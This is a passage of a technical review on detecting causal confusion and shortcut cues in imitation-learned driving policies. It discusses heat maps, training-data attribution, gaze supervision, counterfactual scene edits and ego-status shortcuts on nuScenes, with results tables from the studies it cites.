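With integrated gradients, participants gave the normal model and the shortcut model the same median rating. With the other two methods, the two models' ratings differed, but some participants still recommended the shortcut model, even though most said its maps did not highlight what they expected.

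Participants were more decisive about the model trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut gives correct answers on data like its training data, as the policy that copied the brake light did, so its predictions there don't reveal the problem.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can expose a spurious cue when the tester doesn't know which cue to look for. In their example, a network diagnoses arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, and the engineer who receives the network has no reason to suspect the tag.

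The training images were 12,282 hand X-rays, which the network sorts by stage of growth; 5,778 knee X-rays, which it sorts by severity of arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers added a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, always to images of a single class. Among the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on those of children who had not reached puberty.

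To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to a class other than the cue's. The network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. For a network to count as normal, fewer than 10% could switch, for every cue and class.

With both kinds of network in hand, they compared maps in three ways, again by structural similarity:

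| Measure | Map under test | Compared with | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Relying network, image with the cue | An ideal map marking only the cue | The map finds the cue |
| Cause for concern | Relying network, image without the cue | Normal network, same image | The map gives no warning |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with the cue | Relying network, same image | The map may incriminate a sound network |

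By a rule of thumb in the paper, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one, and anything above 0.75 a strong one. These are the scores for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Known cue: tag | Known cue: blur | Cause for concern: tag | Cause for concern: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
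| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

When the image contains the tag and the tester knows to look for it, the maps show it fairly well. They do much worse on the blur, which has no outline and covers a wide area. However, a table in the appendix lists far better matches for the blur, 0.49 to 0.92, under an abbreviation that seems to describe the same comparison. The blur result is therefore less settled than the main text suggests. Guided backpropagation is best at finding the tag but also the most prone to false alarms, as one would expect, because it draws edges and a text tag is full of them.

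On the dog photographs, gradient maps of normal networks scored 0.76 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, while maps of networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71. Because of these false alarms, a bright spot on the tag gave almost no indication of whether the network used it.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps give no sign of an unknown cue, but three of the four methods have low scores, which on their own scale means that the two networks' maps looked different. I would not count this in favor of heat maps, because the maps from two sound networks trained from different random starts may differ just as much, and none of the measures tests for that. An engineer also usually has only one network to examine and no sound twin to compare it with.

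The study also covered two explanation methods that don't draw heat maps. One, concept activation, starts from a property the tester chooses. The tester collects images that share the property, and a simple classifier learns to recognise them from the network's internal activations. A score measures how strongly the property pushes the network towards a given class. When the testers tested for the tag or the stripes, the scores exposed the network's reliance on them. The scores did not expose reliance on the blur, even when the testers tested for it. Scores for medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, looked alike for normal networks and those that relied on a shortcut, so a tester who checked only anatomy would have learned nothing about the tag.

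A program could propose the concepts by cutting images into segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the program isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Training-example ranking estimates how much each training image affected the network's error on a given test image. For a test image with the tag, tagged training images filled the top of the list. But the tester has to pick a tagged test image to see this. A common quality check was also misleading. It measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's own class, and this share rose for networks that relied on the cue, which would make them look more trustworthy.

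Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in 2020. Half the conditions came with a warning about possible misleading cues. The medians were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
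| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad maps lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have made people somewhat uneasy. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a driving policy that reviewers are unsure about could still be deployed.

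### A cue that is missing from the picture

Knowing what to look for doesn't help if the tester looks at the wrong frame. Suppose a policy computes its braking as

braking = 0.1 × pedestrian + 0.9 × light

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if not. In the recordings, the dashboard light is on whenever the expert brakes for a pedestrian. When the policy drives, the light is off.

| Frame | Braking | Gradient: pedestrian, light | Gradient times input: pedestrian, light |
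|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded: pedestrian, light on | 1.0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Policy driving: pedestrian, light off | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0 |

In the lower row, the car brakes with a tenth of the force it needs and hits the pedestrian. Gradient times input gives the light a score of zero and attributes all the braking to the pedestrian. On a map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the pedestrian would have full brightness and the light would be dark. This map would look more reassuring than the one for the recorded frame, where the policy brakes properly but the pedestrian would reach a brightness of only 0.11.

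The scores correctly divide up the braking that took place, and the light contributed none of it. But an investigator wants to know why the car did not brake, and the reason is that the light was off. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same scores, as does removing one input at a time.

The plain gradient does give the light a score of 0.9, because this formula is linear. In a real network, the output may be flat while the light is off, which would make the gradient zero too. Integrated gradients can also expose the light if the baseline is a frame with the light on and no pedestrian. The pedestrian then scores 0.1 and the light −0.9, which add up to −0.8, the change in braking from 0.9 to 0.1. But only someone who already suspected the light would choose that baseline.

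In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the square, because the image didn't contain it.

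They found it by looking at the training data instead. Training-data attribution scores each training image by its effect on a given prediction. Their version compares two gradients, each of which describes how the network's weights θ would have to change to reduce the loss L on one image:

S(train, test) = cos(∇θ L(train), ∇θ L(test))

A score near 1 means that a small training step on the training image would also reduce the error on the test image. Bacha and George then identify which pixels of the training image affect this score most and show them in a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heat maps marked the square more than the animal.

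The ranking is weaker evidence than the heat maps, because if every training sheep had the square, as the description suggests, any influential sheep would have it too. A test on small everyday photographs gives the heat maps some independent support. Bacha and George kept the 20% of a training image's pixels that their method ranked highest, replaced the rest with the average colour, and took one training step. The error on the matching test image fell by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083.

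This avoids the main obstacle in the 2022 study, where the tester needed a test image that contained the cue. Applied to the failed frame in the braking example, the method should retrieve recorded frames of braking and mark the dashboard light in them, but this is a guess based on an experiment with sheep. The method also started from a known mistake, so someone would first have to see the car fail, at least in simulation. A person would still have to recognise what the marked regions have in common, which is easy for a red square but may not be easy for the rear of a van.

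### From X-rays to traffic

We can infer little about a planner that outputs a path from the exact scores on X-rays and dog photographs, but the pattern probably carries over to cues that resemble the planted ones. A dashboard light is small and sharp-edged like the hospital tag, so a heat map should show it to someone who looks at a frame where the light is on. Dusk or drizzle is more like the blur, so a map is less likely to reveal it.

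Speed and past motion fit the comparison less well. The engineer in the X-ray story may never come across a tagged image, whereas a policy that takes speed as an input receives it in every frame, and the designers know this. Driving is the easier case in that respect. But a policy should rely on its speed to some extent, while any reliance on a hospital tag is a fault because the tag is never a good reason for a diagnosis. A large attribution score for speed is therefore not enough to tell whether the policy relies on speed too much.

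Defenders of heat maps can fairly argue that the maps help once someone knows which cue to check, and the 2022 study supports this for visible cues. Driving engineers already have a list of cues to suspect from the failures of 2019 to 2022. But a map may also mark a cue the network ignores, so engineers still need to confirm a suspicion by changing the cue and watching the output. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to establish which of their networks were faulty. A map adds a quick view of the whole image, which may suggest a cue to test.

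Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, used a heat map to investigate errors by Learning by Cheating, a CARLA policy trained in two stages. A teacher first learns to drive with exact knowledge of the surroundings, and then a student with only cameras and a navigation point learns to copy the teacher. The student sometimes stopped at a red light and never restarted, or set off on red when the opposing traffic moved. To explain one such stop, they blurred the image patch by patch and measured how much the output changed. Most of the effect came from the base of the traffic light's pole.

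They read this as a sign of causal confusion, and it may be one, but they had seen the failure before they looked at the map. They also noticed that the failure occurred mainly when no other vehicles were around, and suggested that the policy may wrongly use other vehicles as a cue. If so, the map could not have shown it, because blurring an empty road can't reveal that the policy depends on a car appearing there.

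### Training a network to look where people look

Researchers can try to train the network to use the right cues instead of searching for wrong ones. This is appealing for unknown shortcuts because nobody has to guess what the wrong cue is. Someone only has to indicate what matters in the scene, and drivers do that by looking at it.

Biswas and colleagues recorded the gaze of seven people driving in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, about 70 minutes in all. For each image x they made two altered copies. In x₊ they blurred everything the driver had not looked at, and in x₋ they blurred what the driver had looked at. They then trained the student further with an added loss:

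max(‖φ(x) − φ(x₊)‖ − ‖φ(x) − φ(x₋)‖ + α, 0)

Here φ stands for the network's internal features and α is a margin. The loss is zero when blurring the looked-at regions changes the features by at least α more than blurring the rest does.

The networks drove 36 simulated routes and received a score out of 100 that combines progress and infractions. The overlap between each network's blur-based map and human gaze was measured as the area marked in both divided by the area marked in either.

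| Further training | Driving score | Overlap with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human driving, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human driving, gaze and control losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and program's driving, control loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and program's driving, gaze and control losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Program's driving with synthetic gaze, both losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

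Anyone choosing among these six networks by how human their maps look would have picked by far the worst driver, one that can hardly drive. The best driver's map was no more human-looking than the original's. Across all six, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.6. Much of this comes from differences in training data, since a network trained further on only 70 minutes of human driving probably loses much of what it had learned. The fairest comparison is between the two networks trained on the mixed data. Adding the gaze loss there improved both the driving and the map, so gaze may well help.

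A program generated the synthetic gaze, placing it first on the car ahead, then on pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. There was no matching run without the gaze loss, so some of the gain from synthetic gaze may come from the extra driving data.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use gaze more directly, with a loss that pushes the activation map of the last convolutional layer to resemble a map of where the driver looked. They chose ten CARLA tasks that seemed likely to produce causal confusion and recorded 20 human drives of each. The driving score was 8.2% higher than with plain cloning on routes from training and 8.5% higher in new combinations of weather and light. These results come from a single trained network per method. The 76% in the paper's abstract compares this gain with that of the next best method.

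The argument for the method assumes that misleading cues don't affect where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that this assumption can fail, because experts get distracted too.

They also tested a planted cue in 15 Atari games, where a symbol on the screen shows the previous action. Gaze training raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 27% with the symbol and 13% without it, which suggests that the training reduces reliance on the symbol. But it doesn't remove the damage, since in 11 of the 15 games the gaze-trained network with the symbol scored lower than plain cloning without it.

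GABRIL's activation maps can be shown live as an explanation. In the two driving scenes the paper shows, they highlight a bicycle, oncoming cars and the road ahead far more clearly than a plain cloned policy's maps do. But training pushed GABRIL's maps to resemble human gaze, so they look sensible partly because they were optimised to. Like Kim and Canny's unfiltered attention maps, they are poor evidence of what the later layers use.

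Recording gaze takes special equipment, so Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replaced it with the judgement of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model receives a frame and the expert's action, and picks the objects that matter for that action. Training then penalises activity in the rest of the image. On the same CARLA recordings as GABRIL, with 20 test drives in each column, the driving scores were:

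| Policy | Training routes | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 47.83 | 12.20 |
| Chosen objects, present frame only | 49.83 | 16.04 |
| Chosen objects, with fading traces from earlier frames | 62.36 | 30.17 |
| The same, with planted icons on the screen | 44.73 | 26.76 |

The full method's gains are large. It also beat the best gaze-based method by about two points, but the standard errors were three to four points, so that difference could easily be chance. Marking the right objects in the present frame helped only a little, and most of the gain came from adding blurred traces of where those objects had recently been. These traces make the map less precise about what matters now, so here too better driving did not come with a more precise map. Gong and colleagues suggest that the traces help partly by compensating for objects the detector missed.

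The planted icons are a version of de Haan and colleagues' dashboard, with a red circle for the brake and arrows for the steering and throttle of the previous moment. With these icons on screen, the full method still drove better than the others but lost 17.6 points on the training routes. Nobody had identified the icons as a shortcut for the vision-language model. The penalty applied to them because they were not among the objects the model selected.

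This protection works only if the wrong cue and the right one are in different places. If a policy follows the car ahead when it should be watching its distance from it, gaze and shortcut fall on the same pixels. Neither OREO nor guidance about where to look can affect how a policy uses a speed measurement. Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that their method is not designed for the copycat problem.

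## Changing the scene to see what the policy responds to

To find out whether a policy relies on a cue, engineers can change the cue and run the policy again. They take a recorded scene x, make a copy x′ that differs in one respect, and compare the outputs:

effect of the change = π(x′) − π(x)

Making such a copy is called a counterfactual edit. Both runs use the same policy, the same random numbers if the policy needs any, and the same input apart from the edit, so the edit must have caused any difference between the outputs. This test is impossible with a human driver, who can't drive through the same moment twice, once with a pedestrian and once without.

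Changing a traffic light from red to green in the image shows whether the network uses the light's colour or only its presence, which a heat map that marks the light can't show. The change also shows how far the output moves and in which direction. An edit can also add a cue that is missing from the picture. In the earlier braking example, the heat map for the collision frame didn't highlight the dashboard light, but switching the light on in that frame raises the braking from 0.1 to 1.0.

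Editing a scene can reveal that a policy relies on a cue, such as a light, only if someone thinks to change that cue. If a hundred edits leave the output unchanged, the policy may still rely on a cue that none of them changed. An edit also can't show whether the policy should respond to what was changed, so each study needs a standard for which responses are right.

### Removing objects one at a time

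Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used edits to find the object that made a driver stop. They trained a network on Honda's recordings of everyday driving, 104 hours in all, to label about a second of video as "Go" or "Stop". The network is an action classifier and never drives. For each stop, the procedure was:

1. Detect and track every vehicle and pedestrian.
2. Remove one of them from all the frames by masking its pixels and deleting it from the network's list of objects.
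3. Run the network again and record its confidence in "Go".
4. Repeat for each object, and name the one whose removal gives the highest confidence.

Li and colleagues compared the named object with the one that human annotators marked as the reason for the driver's action. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten thresholds for how much the two outlines must overlap.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
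|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Predicted human gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Object with the highest attention weight | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Kim and Canny's masking test, adapted to objects | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Object removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

In congestion, the two methods that remove something and rerun the network did far better than attention weights alone, but the gap was small for crossing vehicles.

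These scores measure how well the test matches the annotators' judgments of what made the human stop, which may differ from what makes the network stop. If the network had learned to stop whenever another car's brake lights came on, a perfect test would identify that car, but it would be marked wrong if the human had stopped for something else.

Removing an object also creates a scene that the network may never have seen. To prepare the network for such scenes, Li and colleagues deleted a random object from "Go" scenes during training and kept the label, which raised accuracy for parked vehicles from 24.7% to 39.8%. They couldn't do the same with "Stop" scenes, because a driver who stops behind another car at a red light would still stop if that car were gone.

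Removing an object from a scene can change more than whether that object is present. In one example from Li and colleagues, masking any one of a group of crossing pedestrians gave a high "Go" score, although the driver would still have had to stop for the others. They suspected that the masking also weakened the network's representation of the people next to the gap. When they instead painted over each pedestrian with plausible background, the scores fell. *DROID* (2021), a longer version of the work, redesigned the driver model but still identified objects using only the driver's response as supervision.

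Removing one object at a time, like Kim and Canny's filter, can miss two objects when either alone is enough to make the policy stop. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting from an empty road and adding objects. But adding each object alone can miss a car in the next lane that matters only when something blocks the policy's own lane, because adding that car to an empty road would have no effect.

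### Deleting road users that people judged irrelevant

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used human judgements, collected in advance, as its standard for which road users matter. Five labellers watched each 20-second scene from a Waymo dataset and marked every road user that influenced the self-driving car. A road user marked by even one labeller counted as causal, so that the rest would almost certainly be irrelevant. On average, only 13% of road users were causal.

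Roelofs and colleagues tested forecasters, which predict a vehicle's path but don't control it. The forecasters predicted the path of the car that recorded the data, so the task resembles open-loop imitation. Each forecaster outputs six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The table shows how much this error changed, up or down, when road users were deleted from the input. The last column is for one forecaster, MultiPath++.

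| Deleted road users | Average size of the change, all models | Scenes in which the error fell |
|---|---|---|
| All causal ones | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| As many irrelevant ones as there are causal ones | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All that stayed still | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 25–38% of its original size, depending on the model and counting both increases and decreases. The average error of MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because decreases in some scenes cancelled most of the increases in others. In most scenes the error hardly changed, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, sometimes by as much as 8 metres.

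When equal numbers of road users are deleted, removing causal ones affects the forecasts nearly three times as much as removing irrelevant ones, so the forecasters do distinguish between them. Their sensitivity to irrelevant road users could be a shortcut, and Roelofs and colleagues mention the number of cars in a distant car park as a possible cue. But deleting all the irrelevant road users empties most of the scene, and the forecasters may have been trained on few scenes like that. Some of the altered predictions also broke the rules of the road map, which suggests that the forecasters had used other cars to infer where the road goes, much as PilotNet's heat maps marked parked cars along an unpainted road.

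If unfamiliar scenes are the problem, training with random deletions should reduce the relative change. When Roelofs and colleagues dropped stationary road users with a probability of 0.1 during training, it fell only from 25.1% to 22.3%. Unfamiliarity could still be the cause, because dropping a tenth of them leaves many more in the scene than the test does.

### Generating images that reverse the decision

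Deleting an object shows whether it matters, but not which of its properties matter. Two studies from the French company Valeo let a program search for the change. The program looks for an image as similar as possible to the original that gets the opposite decision:

min over z of L(M(G(z)), y) + λ · distance(z, z₀)

M is the network under test and y is the opposite decision. G is a generator that turns a list of numbers z into a street scene, and z₀ is the list that reproduces the original image. The loss L is small when M gives the decision y, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes.

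A search over raw pixels tends to find a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. The generator is needed to restrict the search to images that look like street scenes.

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) tests a classifier, trained on 20,000 labelled scenes, that decides from one image whether a car can move forward or must stop or slow down. The method searches for edits that flip this decision, keeping every object's outline in place and changing only its appearance. The edited images come from BDD100k, a large collection of driving scenes. The search flipped the decision in more than 99.5% of cases, so the useful information is in what it changed to do so.

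The search often changed traffic lights or the brake lights of the car ahead. In one image it turned the traffic light green and the brake lights off, which left it unclear whether both changes were needed. Jacob and colleagues then allowed the search to alter only the traffic light. The policy's decision still switched to "move forward", although a stopped car was blocking the way.

When Jacob and colleagues restricted the search to buildings, they found that a green gleam on a facade could make the classifier output "move forward" and a red one could make it output "stop". Nobody had planted this flaw, and finding it didn't require observing a crash. The classifier may respond to red and green light wherever it appears, in which case a neon sign might mislead it. But Jacob and colleagues show individual examples and don't report how often a gleam changes the decision. Since the search is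 designed to find changes that flip the output, real facades may seldom have the same effect.

STEEX can't move a car, so it can't test whether distance matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that composes each scene from 40 blobs, each with its own position, size and style. The search can move, add or remove objects, and the user can limit it to one of these changes. For one image that the classifier had not labelled "stop", moving the car ahead closer and brightening its brake lights changed the decision. Adding another car with its brake lights on also changed the decision, which Zemni and colleagues had not expected.

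OCTET has to rebuild the original image before editing it, and the rebuilt version isn't identical. The classifier's decision stayed the same after this step in 91.3% of images, but changed in the other 8.7% before OCTET had made any intended edit.

Zemni and colleagues also tested whether people could use the edited images to find a fault. They trained a classifier to judge whether a car can turn right, and planted a flaw that made cars on the left also affect its answer. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning saw 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half also saw OCTET's edited versions. All 40 then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new, unedited images.

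| Group | People | Decisions predicted correctly | People who mentioned the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw edited images | 20 | 70% | 65% |
| Saw only images and decisions | 20 | 52.5% | 0% |

This result is much clearer than those of the heat-map studies by Adebayo and colleagues, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the classifier's decisions in the chosen images were wrong, so participants had good reason to suspect a fault, and the questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problem. A driving policy about to go on the road will usually look competent. The comparison group also saw no explanations, so the study can't show whether edited images work better than heat maps. Even with the edits, 7 of the 20 people didn't mention the left side.

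### Moving objects in front of a planner that drives

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited the scenes given to a planner that can drive by itself in the CARLA simulator. The planner, also called PlanT 2.0, learned by imitating a rule-based expert, from about 500,000 samples. It receives a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, as well as the route, the speed limit and a simple road map. Moving a car means changing a few numbers, so the edit doesn't leave visual artifacts, as editing a photograph might.

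The planner drives well in the simulator, scoring 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, compared with 97.0 for the expert. Many of its failures occurred while passing obstacles, and the edits helped explain why.

| Edit | Planner's response | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Move a construction site to the opposite lane or the roadside | Still swerves as though the site were in its own lane | A fixed reaction to construction sites |
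| Remove the cones but leave the warning sign | Doesn't avoid the obstacle | Relies on the cones |
| Rotate the planner's own car by 10–15° while traffic is oncoming | Planned speed jumps to that of normal driving | Uses its own heading as a sign that the road is clear |
| Move the car to less than 6 m from a parked car that is about to pull out | Plans to drive at 36 km/h | Has learned the usual timing of the scene |
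| Raise the speed limit where a pedestrian is crossing | Plans to stop closer to the pedestrian | Uses the limit to guess its own speed |

The heading shortcut resembles the brake light on the dashboard. The expert passes an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so whenever the car is turned in the recordings, that lane is clear. When PlanT 2.0 drives, its heading results from its own earlier decisions. If it starts to pass at the wrong moment, the turn itself prompts it to continue. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of mistake self-delusion.

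The speed-limit problem may be a side effect of avoiding another shortcut. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's current speed out of the input because including it made driving worse in preliminary experiments, an effect they attribute to causal confusion. Without that input, the planner seems to estimate the car's speed from the speed limit.

The heading result appeared in four scenarios, with the jump at about the same angle each time, but the parked-car curve comes from one recorded moment and the construction result from individual pictures. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied training data, but they didn't retrain the planner to check whether the shortcuts would disappear. They also warn that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA or its expert. Real construction sites, for example, are unlikely to have the same cones in the same arrangement every time.

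### Tests on released planners in 2026

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed road users inside the network of SparseDrive, a large camera-based planner trained by imitation. SparseDrive keeps an internal entry for each road user it detects. *CADET* replaced one entry at a time with a blank and measured how far the planned path moved, using the nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore.

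They count a road user as relevant if it overlaps the car's likely path or could soon collide with it, with adjustments for its type and how confidently the planner detected it. On average, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But in some frames the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a real cause did, so a large effect alone doesn't identify a shortcut. This physical rule can also be wrong, since a careful driver may slow down beside a stationary school bus before any child steps out.

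Guo and colleagues found a flaw in the obvious way to test a repair. If the repair hides every object classified as irrelevant under the physical rule, and the test then deletes those same objects, the plan doesn't change and the planner gets a perfect stability score, even if the classification is wrong.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six released policies respond to a pedestrian. Three are planners that don't use language. The others, SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, combine vision, language and driving. For each frame, the researchers made one copy without the pedestrian and another darkened to resemble night.

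They checked the edits more carefully than most earlier studies did. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5% of the images after removal, and in 89.9% after darkening. To measure the effect of the painted patch itself, they pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches changed the plans 5–17% as much as removing a pedestrian did.

The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore in which a pedestrian was near the car's path. Because the recorded car was usually standing still, Yang and colleagues also gave the policies false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. They then selected the 787 cases, across the six policies, in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. Seeing the pedestrian both moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

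False speeds are a questionable edit because they can conflict with the policy's other inputs. AutoVLA, for example, receives several frames from each camera, and these may show a stationary car while the speed input is 8 metres per second. But the false speeds probably don't explain the result, because the avoidance rate was about the same at the recorded speeds (one in 53 cases). An earlier stop for another object doesn't explain it either, because the selected plans continued towards the pedestrian.

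Darkening the image changed the plans more, on average, than removing the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan, which seems too strong, since people often drive more slowly at night. The comparison also includes many scenes with a stationary car, where removing the pedestrian should change nothing. The failure to respond to a pedestrian in the planned path is therefore better evidence of a fault than the response to lighting. But it doesn't identify a shortcut, because the test doesn't show what the policies were using instead.

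### From one frame to a whole drive

The test examines a single 2.5-second plan, but a car makes a new plan many times before it reaches anyone, so the 1.9% doesn't mean that the policies would hit the pedestrian in the other 98.1% of cases. A policy that brakes late would seem to ignore the pedestrian in the early frames. SimLingo's result is also hard to generalize, because it learned in a simulator and the test used real photographs.

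Small effects can accumulate as the policy drives, as other errors do. Suppose a policy sets its next speed to 0.95 times its current speed plus a fixed amount, and a roadside billboard lowers that amount by 0.1 metres per second. Removing the billboard from one recorded frame raises the planned speed by 0.1 metres per second. If the billboard stays out of view while the policy drives, the difference grows with each step and approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 metres per second.

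A reasonable response in one frame can also lead to a crash later. PlanT 2.0 learned to slow down before a parked car pulled out, because the arrangement of parked cars in that CARLA scenario predicts the event. The simulator times the parked car's exit by the speed of the approaching car, so when the planner brakes early, the parked car starts late. The early braking looks like foresight in a recording, but it brings the planner closer to the parked car than the expert ever got, and the planner then accelerates and hits it.

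*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a related criticism of the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives that also supplied the 246 Singapore scenes. The paper argues that this version's tests don't account for compounding errors or causal confusion, because they start from situations close to the expert's. Editing scenes partly overcomes this by creating combinations the expert never met, such as a car turned to face oncoming traffic, but it can't show how often the policy would get into that position.

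The same uncertainty affects *CADET*'s attempt to measure harm. When Guo and colleagues hid the irrelevant objects from SparseDrive, its standard open-loop scores changed by less than 0.1 metres. They conclude that these scores don't detect changes in what the planner relies on. The change could also be small because the planner's reliance on those objects is mostly harmless. Driving the same routes in a simulator with and without the objects would help to separate the two explanations. Gerstenecker and colleagues had such a simulator, but their edits test single predictions, so they don't show how many more collisions PlanT 2.0 would have on a route where the construction sites have no cones.

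## Ego speed and target points as shortcuts, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, two groups found that a policy can score well on the nuScenes recordings without any input showing the road. Guo and colleagues later used the same recordings.

On nuScenes, a planner outputs a path for the next three seconds. Researchers usually report its average distance from the path the human drove, and the share of plans that would hit a recorded road user. Besides camera images, many planners receive the car's own speed, acceleration, recent motion and route command, which researchers call ego status.

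### Planning without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network on ego status alone. Its 21 input numbers encode the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network has two hidden layers and predicts six future positions and headings. They compared this network with VAD-Base, a planner that finds road users and lane lines in camera images and also receives ego status.

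| Inputs | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| The same, with acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| The same, with velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| The same, with the command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD-Base: cameras, ego status and command | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

The network without cameras came closer to the human's path than VAD-Base did. VAD-Base had fewer collisions, but only by two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision measure is also coarse. It marks obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares, which counts about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although none of the drivers hit anything.

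The command given to the policy reveals roughly where the human driver went. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" or "right" whenever the recorded car moves more than two metres to that side within the next three seconds.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the past positions, because a human driver, not the policy, had produced them. They also added a third measure, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road.

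| Policy | Ego status | Average error | Collision rate | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | Speed only | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

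Without ego status, both camera-based planners produced paths further from the human driver's than a rule that keeps the car's current speed and heading. The rule does well because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where the car's motion over the next three seconds is usually similar to its motion over the last three.

Training a planner to recognise the road can even make these scores worse. Li and colleagues built a simple camera planner without ego status, then trained a second version to recognise lane lines and road edges as well. The second version crossed the road edge less often (2.60% of plans compared with 4.26%), and its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. But turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes. Over all scenes, the second version did worse on both of the usual scores, with average error rising from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and collision rate from 0.59%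 to 0.89%.

### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues altered the inputs to a trained VAD-Base one at a time to find out which ones it relied on. A higher detection score means the network is better at finding road users.

| Altered input | Average error | Collision rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Snow added to the images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 36.1 |
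| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 45.5 |
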